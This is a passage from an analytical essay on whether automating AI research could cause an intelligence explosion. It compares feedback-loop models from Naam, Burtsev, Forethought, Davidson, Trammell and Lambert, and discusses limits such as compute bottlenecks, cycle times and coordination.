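But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If uplift was still below 1.17 after the first eight points, the next eight must have raised it by more than 15% each for it to reach a factor of four. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to keep rising, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

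The result also depends on r. If software efficiency has grown tenfold a year rather than threefold, r is 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, so the estimated 9% would already be enough. In a METR note, Cunningham and Parker Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They are most uncertain about the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

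### Naam's fivefold to tenfold shortfall

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone cause runaway growth. The chart beside this estimate credits a model from the Elasticity Institute, to which Cunningham and all eight co-authors belong.

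Their survey-based figure of 9% implies that the feedback is too weak by a factor of only 1.8. But their paper contains a second method, which leads to Naam's range if one fills in a missing number. It calculates the gain from each point as

gain in research effort = γ × share of research spending that goes on running AI

Here γ measures how much one point of capability is worth in additional AI workers. Earlier research by Epoch implies a value between 0.15 and 0.3, so making every AI worker one point better is worth about as much as having 15% to 30% more of them. The spending share is a proxy for an elasticity, as it would be for the exponents in the Cobb-Douglas formula.

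Nobody outside the AI companies knows the share. If it is 10%, each point raises research effort by 1.5% to 3%. The test requires 15%, so the feedback is 5 to 10 times too weak. This calculation is a reconstruction that reproduces the published range exactly, though Naam may have used other inputs.

On this reading, the shortfall arose mostly because AI was doing little of the research. If half of research spending went to AI workers, each point would raise effort by 7.5% to 15%. If all of it did, the gain would be 15% to 30%, which is at or above the threshold. A small gain today is therefore weak evidence that progress would fail to accelerate once research was fully automated.

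The share may also be changing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, and it could still be small.

Less than six weeks after Naam's essay, METR published an estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. The estimate conflicts with one of the essay's supporting points, that there were no signs of acceleration. But it doesn't directly contradict the essay's claim about the strength of the loop, because progress can speed up without passing the threshold, as Burtsev's model shows.

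A more direct test compares the increase in uplift with the increase in capability. Suppose that uplift at Anthropic rose from fourfold in March 2026, as the staff survey found, to tenfold in October, as Cotra estimates. The company's models had been gaining about a point a month since early 2025. At that pace they would have gained seven points by October, or fourteen at twice that pace.

| Uplift in October 2026 | Gain in research effort per point | How many times stronger the feedback would have to be |
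|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.6% to 13% | 1.2 to 4.3 |
| Fivefold | 0.9% to 3.2% | 5 to 18 |

The low end of each gain is based on fourteen points and a labour weight of 0.55 in research effort. The high end is based on seven points, with the whole uplift counted as research effort. If r is 1, a tenfold uplift would mean Naam's estimate was too pessimistic, while a fivefold uplift would be consistent with it. Cotra derived the tenfold figure from the pace of progress rather than by measuring researchers' work, so it can't settle whether Naam was too pessimistic. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and asks for better data.

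### Temporary speedups when r is below 1

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, doubts that the threshold matters so much. In his introduction to the essay, he expected AI to become superhuman in most respects with or without an intelligence explosion. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), he questions whether debates about AI safety should centre on one. Progress can indeed become much faster for months or years even if r is below 1.

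Progress keeps accelerating only if research input grows more than 1/r times as fast as software improves. At r = 0.8, research input has to grow by more than 1.25% for each 1% improvement in software. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, input grows by only 1% for each 1% improvement, so progress slows. But while companies are still automating the work, a slightly better model may take over an entire task that people used to do. Research input can then jump by far more than 1.25% for each 1% improvement, until few tasks are left to automate.

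Suppose r is 0.8 and λ is 1. Hiring and new chips double research input every year, which keeps software progress steady. Over one year, AI gradually triples research input on top of that, and afterwards its contribution stays at a factor of three. Solving Jones's equation gives the following pace:

| Time since AI began to help | Pace of software progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 |
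| 1 year | 2.0 |
| 2 years | 1.3 |
| 3 years | 1.1 |
| 4 years | 1.1 |

The software ends up about 2.4 times (3^0.8) as good as it would have been without AI, but its growth rate returns almost to normal. After one year, the temporary doubling would look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". In one of their examples, the total compute for training is the sum of the compute used by two processes, and AI can improve only the second. By Amdahl's law, each further improvement to that process then saves less of the total.

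Some parts also have limited room to improve. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making models cheaper to run, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures. A spurt could continue if AI learned to improve the harder parts before the easy ones reached their limits.

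In Burtsev's model, feedback that starts above the threshold also weakens, because research gets harder as a line of work approaches its limits. If difficulty rises in inverse proportion to the remaining distance, a reproduction number that starts at 2 falls to 1 halfway to the limit, provided the boost from better AI stays the same. Progress then stops compounding unless researchers find a new approach with more room for improvement.

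Full automation could bring a much larger one-off speedup. Davidson and Houlden estimate that replacing all human researchers would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8. They treat this jump separately from r. They assume software quality had been doubling every three months, so an eightfold speedup would cut the doubling time to about eleven days.

How long the speedup lasts depends on r. With λ at 1 and r at 0.5, the pace would return to its old level in under three months, after three doublings. With r at 0.8, that would take about fourteen months, and the software would by then have doubled twelve times, which would have taken three years at the old pace.

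## How weak loops combine, and what holds them back

The threshold at r = 1 applies to a single isolated loop, but AI development has several loops running at once. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more copies of the software. Two loops that would each level off alone can keep growing if each also feeds the other.

### Two loops that feed each other

Suppose a 1% improvement in AI software makes the next version of the software 0.5% better, and chips feed themselves just as strongly. Alone, either loop turns a one-off 1% gain into a total of 2% and then stops. Now add links between them, so that 1% better software also makes the next chips 0.6% better, and 1% better chips do the same for the next software:

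next software gain = 0.5 × software gain + 0.6 × chip gain

next chip gain = 0.6 × software gain + 0.5 × chip gain

If both improve by 1%, each gains 1.1% in the next round and 1.21% in the one after. The combined strength is 1.1, although no number in the equations is above 0.6. The gains also keep growing if only the software improves at first:

| Round | Software gain | Chip gain | Software gain without the links |
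|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.60% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.61% | 0.60% | 0.25% |
| 3 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.13% |
| 4 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 1.07% | 1.07% | 0.004% |

The links have to be strong in both directions. With each loop at 0.5, the combined strength is 0.5 plus the square root of the product of the two link strengths. If 1% better software made chips 0.9% better, but 1% better chips made software only 0.1% better, the link strengths would be 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined strength would be 0.8.

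The weaker two loops are, the stronger the links between them must be for the pair to pass the threshold. Compilers and chip design each had an estimated loop gain of about 0.2 or less in the earlier sections. Two loops with a gain of 0.2 and equally strong links between them would pass the threshold only if each link were above 0.8, four times the gain of either loop.

### Developers who share improvements

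The same arithmetic applies to companies. Suppose three AI developers each have a loop of strength 0.7, and each also gains 0.2% from a 1% improvement at either of the other two. The group's strength is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, so improvements keep growing as they spread among the three, though they would die out in any one company alone.

Burtsev derives this result for groups of any size and simulates three cases, measuring progress in each on a scale that ends at the limit of current research methods. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is halfway along the scale, and superintelligence is at 80%.

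| Case | Research effort | Delay round the loop | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open developers that share a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Competing international blocs | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

The open developers have the shortest final stretch despite putting in the least effort, and none of them is above the threshold alone. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the dates aren't forecasts. But the model shows why measuring one company's loop may not be enough. METR's assessment of Anthropic couldn't measure how much Anthropic's discoveries speed up its rivals, or how much of that benefit comes back to Anthropic. Hanson expected leaks to keep any one company from pulling far ahead, but in this model the same leaks can push the whole industry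 over the threshold.

### Research money as another link

Sales can also connect loops by paying for research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with technological feedback in one model. It treats the economy as a network of sectors in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's model. Growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising, if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome those diminishing returns.

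An invented example shows how money can raise the combined strength above 1. If the links between the software and chip loops weaken from 0.6 to 0.4, the combined strength falls to 0.9. Suppose also that 1% better software or chips raises revenue by 0.5%, and that 1% more research money makes the next version of both 0.2% better. That adds 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, to each of the four numbers in the equations, so the combined strength becomes 0.6 + 0.5, or 1.1.

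Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, that assumes full automation of software research and automation of 5% of the work in other sectors. Simulated output becomes infinite, a singularity, within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this outcome as long as further tasks are automated fast enough.

The 5% could matter because it carries gains from software into the rest of the economy. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, expect abundant AI to boost technology outside AI and the production of ordinary goods and services. But the simulation also assumes that AI does all software research, which no company has reported achieving.

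### Forethought's three loops

Forethought has estimated how likely each of three loops is to sustain acceleration once AI does all the work in it. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms and training data. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories.

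| Loop | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | – | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |

The chances come from Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* and leave out regulation and other deliberate limits. All the figures are very rough.

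For chip technology, Forethought starts from an r of about 5, based on past hardware research. It assumes that human thinking makes up 60% of that research, which lowers r to 3. It then doubles r to 6, because better chips can also train more capable models, and cuts it to about 4, because improvements are getting harder to find. It makes a further cut, of unstated size, because current chip technology is approaching its limits. These adjustments are large and mostly guesswork, which helps explain why Forethought gives a probability of only 65% even though its central estimate is so far above 1.

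In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so r is about 1 even if the robots never improve, and higher if they do. Scarce raw materials could lower r, though in the past innovation has more than made up for scarcity.

Forethought adds the r values when loops run together. If r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chips, doubling all past research makes software 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as efficient and chips 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as good. The amount of AI labour depends on the product of the two, so it more than doubles, rising 2.14-fold. Progress therefore accelerates, as it does whenever the r values sum to more than 1.

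Forethought gives the software and chip technology loops together a 75% chance of sustaining acceleration. If its separate estimates for the two were independent, the chance that at least one could do so alone would be 82.5%. The combined figure is lower because Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For instance, if greater intelligence turns out to help little with research, all three loops are weaker.

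### Limited computing power

METR (2026) lists several things that could make an acceleration fizzle out, including shortages of data and of computing power for experiments, but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Computing power is the most studied of these limits. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses ρ = −0.2 in the CES formula as its main example. At that value, unlimited AI labour would speed up research only about thirtyfold if the supply of chips stayed fixed. The table, which gives labour and compute equal weights, shows how quickly the gains shrink.

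| AI labour compared with the start | Pace if ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.8 times | 2.4 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 6.0 times | 3.9 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 10 times | 4.9 times |
| 1 million times | 1,000 times | 24 times | 5.6 times |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 times | 5.7 times |

The value of −0.4 comes from a study of American manufacturing. Epoch AI has cited it to argue that acceleration through software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Other economic estimates range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the starting pace. A ceiling also makes rising difficulty harder to overcome, because more AI labour hardly helps near the ceiling, while each new idea still takes more research than the last. Progress therefore slows.

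Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought article, doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could change it by many powers of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer ones. Eight AI researchers answered a survey question about ability, and their median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

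Davidson's strongest reply is that better software lets researchers run more of the experiments they need on the same chips. If algorithms become twice as efficient, researchers can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count. But over ten years, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell, yet progress in algorithms didn't slow down. This is good evidence that the number of large experiments doesn't rigidly limit progress, though growing research staffs may have hidden a milder limit.

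Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the limit directly in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to see how each company's mix of researchers and chips changed as computing got cheaper relative to wages. The companies shifted strongly towards chips, which implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, far above the level at which a ceiling appears.

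When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power, the estimate fell to −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. There isn't enough data to tell which version is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The second version depends on the number of large experiments, which that assumption determines.

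Davidson thinks ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, the ceiling matters little until AI labour has grown at least a thousandfold. Even so, Davidson gives only a 10% to 40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

### Cycle times that can't shrink to zero

Even with enough computing power, each trip round a strong loop takes time. In the simplest models, r above 1 leads to a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability passes every finite level. Ord proves that this requires infinitely many trips to fit into a finite time. If the first trip takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, they all finish within four years. But if the trips take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, and growth has no vertical asymptote, however much each trip adds.

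Cycle times are unlikely to shrink to zero. Among Ord's examples of loops, changing an agent's scaffolding takes seconds, a better main training run takes months, and inventing a successor to today's most advanced lithography machines takes decades. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of useful changes if nothing else improved.

A minimum cycle time rules out an asymptote but still allows rapid progress, as Ord stresses. Suppose each trip around the loop makes AI 10% better. The first trip takes twelve weeks, and each one after that is 10% shorter until they reach a minimum of two weeks. At the start, AI improves at about 50% a year. Less than two years later, the trips reach their minimum length and AI is improving about twelvefold a year.

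In Burtsev's model, each cycle can multiply a small improvement by at most the reproduction number, however large the research budget. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Spending more helps only until growth reaches that rate, after which faster growth requires a shorter cycle.

### More researchers or faster ones

Automating research would make it cheap to add researchers, but extra researchers don't always speed up a large team. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity within ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them, in that order.

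Faster thinking avoids part of this problem. Suppose a fifth of the thinking in a project has to happen in sequence, because each idea builds on the last. By Amdahl's law, 30 researchers would finish the thinking 4.4 times as fast as one, while a single researcher who thinks 30 times as fast would finish it 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden's 900-fold rise in research labour comes partly from adding researchers, so it overstates the gain unless the work divides perfectly. Neither adding researchers nor speeding up their thinking shortens an experiment whose steps must happen in sequence.

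Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps a team divide, coordinate and recombine its work. Carlini's use of GCC to give each agent a different bug is a simple example.

In Trammell's model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or ways of coordinating them. If coordination improves as quickly as the number of researchers grows, the usual threshold of r = 1 still applies. If it improves more slowly than that, but still faster than technology in general, progress accelerates later and less sharply. If it improves even more slowly, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. A historical r above 1 would therefore not be enough to predict acceleration, though an r below 1 would still rule it out if software is the only thing improving.

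AI systems that do research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New copies can start with the same knowledge and read one another's experiment logs without any training, which could bring a large one-time gain. They can also become more intelligent as well as more numerous. Copies of one model currently share the same biases, but Trammell expects that companies will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

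Hardly anyone has measured how well AI research can be divided. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. The results would show when extra agents start duplicating one another's work, and how much improved coordination tools help.

### "Lossy" self-improvement

The researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to improve itself but to lose much of the benefit to friction. In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

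Agents do best when they have a single score to raise, but a leading model has to do many things well at once. Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a model after its main training run lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model must keep its other abilities. Automated machine learning, a field that tried to find better model designs by computer search, attracted similar hopes between 2017 and 2022, but it never changed how Lambert worked.

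People also have to direct the agents. According to Lambert, a researcher gets large gains from three or four agents, only some people benefit from 30 or 40, and few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. Models may eventually assign the work, but Lambert expects them to run into the same problem, since similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Company leaders will also keep deciding which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing power.

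These losses don't necessarily stop the loop from passing the threshold. In Burtsev's model, if the boost that better AI gives to research is twice the rise in difficulty, the loop passes the threshold as long as more than half of the boost survives. A 40% loss leaves a reproduction number of 1.2, and a 60% loss leaves 0.8. Lambert gives no figure for the losses, so we can't tell from the argument which side of the threshold AI research is on. The losses would shrink if models got better at judging their own work, and grow if code piled up faster than people could review it, as it did at the company that He and colleagues studied.

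METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is consistent with Lambert's prediction that 2026 would feel like "a huge step" as companies used AI to polish their existing methods. The disagreement is about what happens afterwards, because Lambert doubts that such polishing will lead to the new kinds of method needed for progress to keep accelerating.

### Why most brakes bind chip loops harder

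Chips have a much longer cycle than software, and a slow loop can hold back a fast one. In the example with a combined strength of 1.1, if new software and new chips each take three months to arrive, the flow of improvements doubles every 1.8 years. If chips take two years instead, it doubles only about every eight years. Even if software updates were instant, doubling would still take about seven years, because the software loop is too weak to grow without better chips.

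Limits on parallel work also affect chips more than software. Researchers can test many software ideas on small models at once, but an experiment with a manufacturing process has to pass through a factory. If each experiment takes six weeks and depends on the result of the previous one, a team can run fewer than nine a year, however many AI researchers it has.

Improvements in chip technology probably also face more friction than improvements in software. An AI company can change its own training code, but a chip improvement may have to pass through a designer, a manufacturer and several equipment makers. Forethought also expects chip research to be harder to automate, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, because the work is more varied and AI developers have less data to train on. Much of the knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at companies outside the AI industry. Forethought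 expects chip production to be automated last because it also requires advanced robots.

Limited computing power, by contrast, is a bigger problem for the software loop, which by definition uses only existing chips. Chip loops increase the supply, which could restart an acceleration that had stalled for lack of compute, but only as fast as companies could build factories, data centres and power plants. In one of Burtsev's examples, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, and the capacity available when AGI arrives is twice what AGI needs. If capacity then grows by about 28% a year, it takes roughly 16 years to reach what superintelligence needs, while the software would be ready in 12.

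Forethought considers two outcomes fairly plausible if software can't sustain a long acceleration alone. Software might improve rapidly by a factor of about a thousand and then slow down, with chip loops driving acceleration later. Or the software and chip technology loops might both be too weak, so acceleration would have to wait for automated chip production. In that case, progress would start at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speed up gradually until AI capability doubled every few months or faster.
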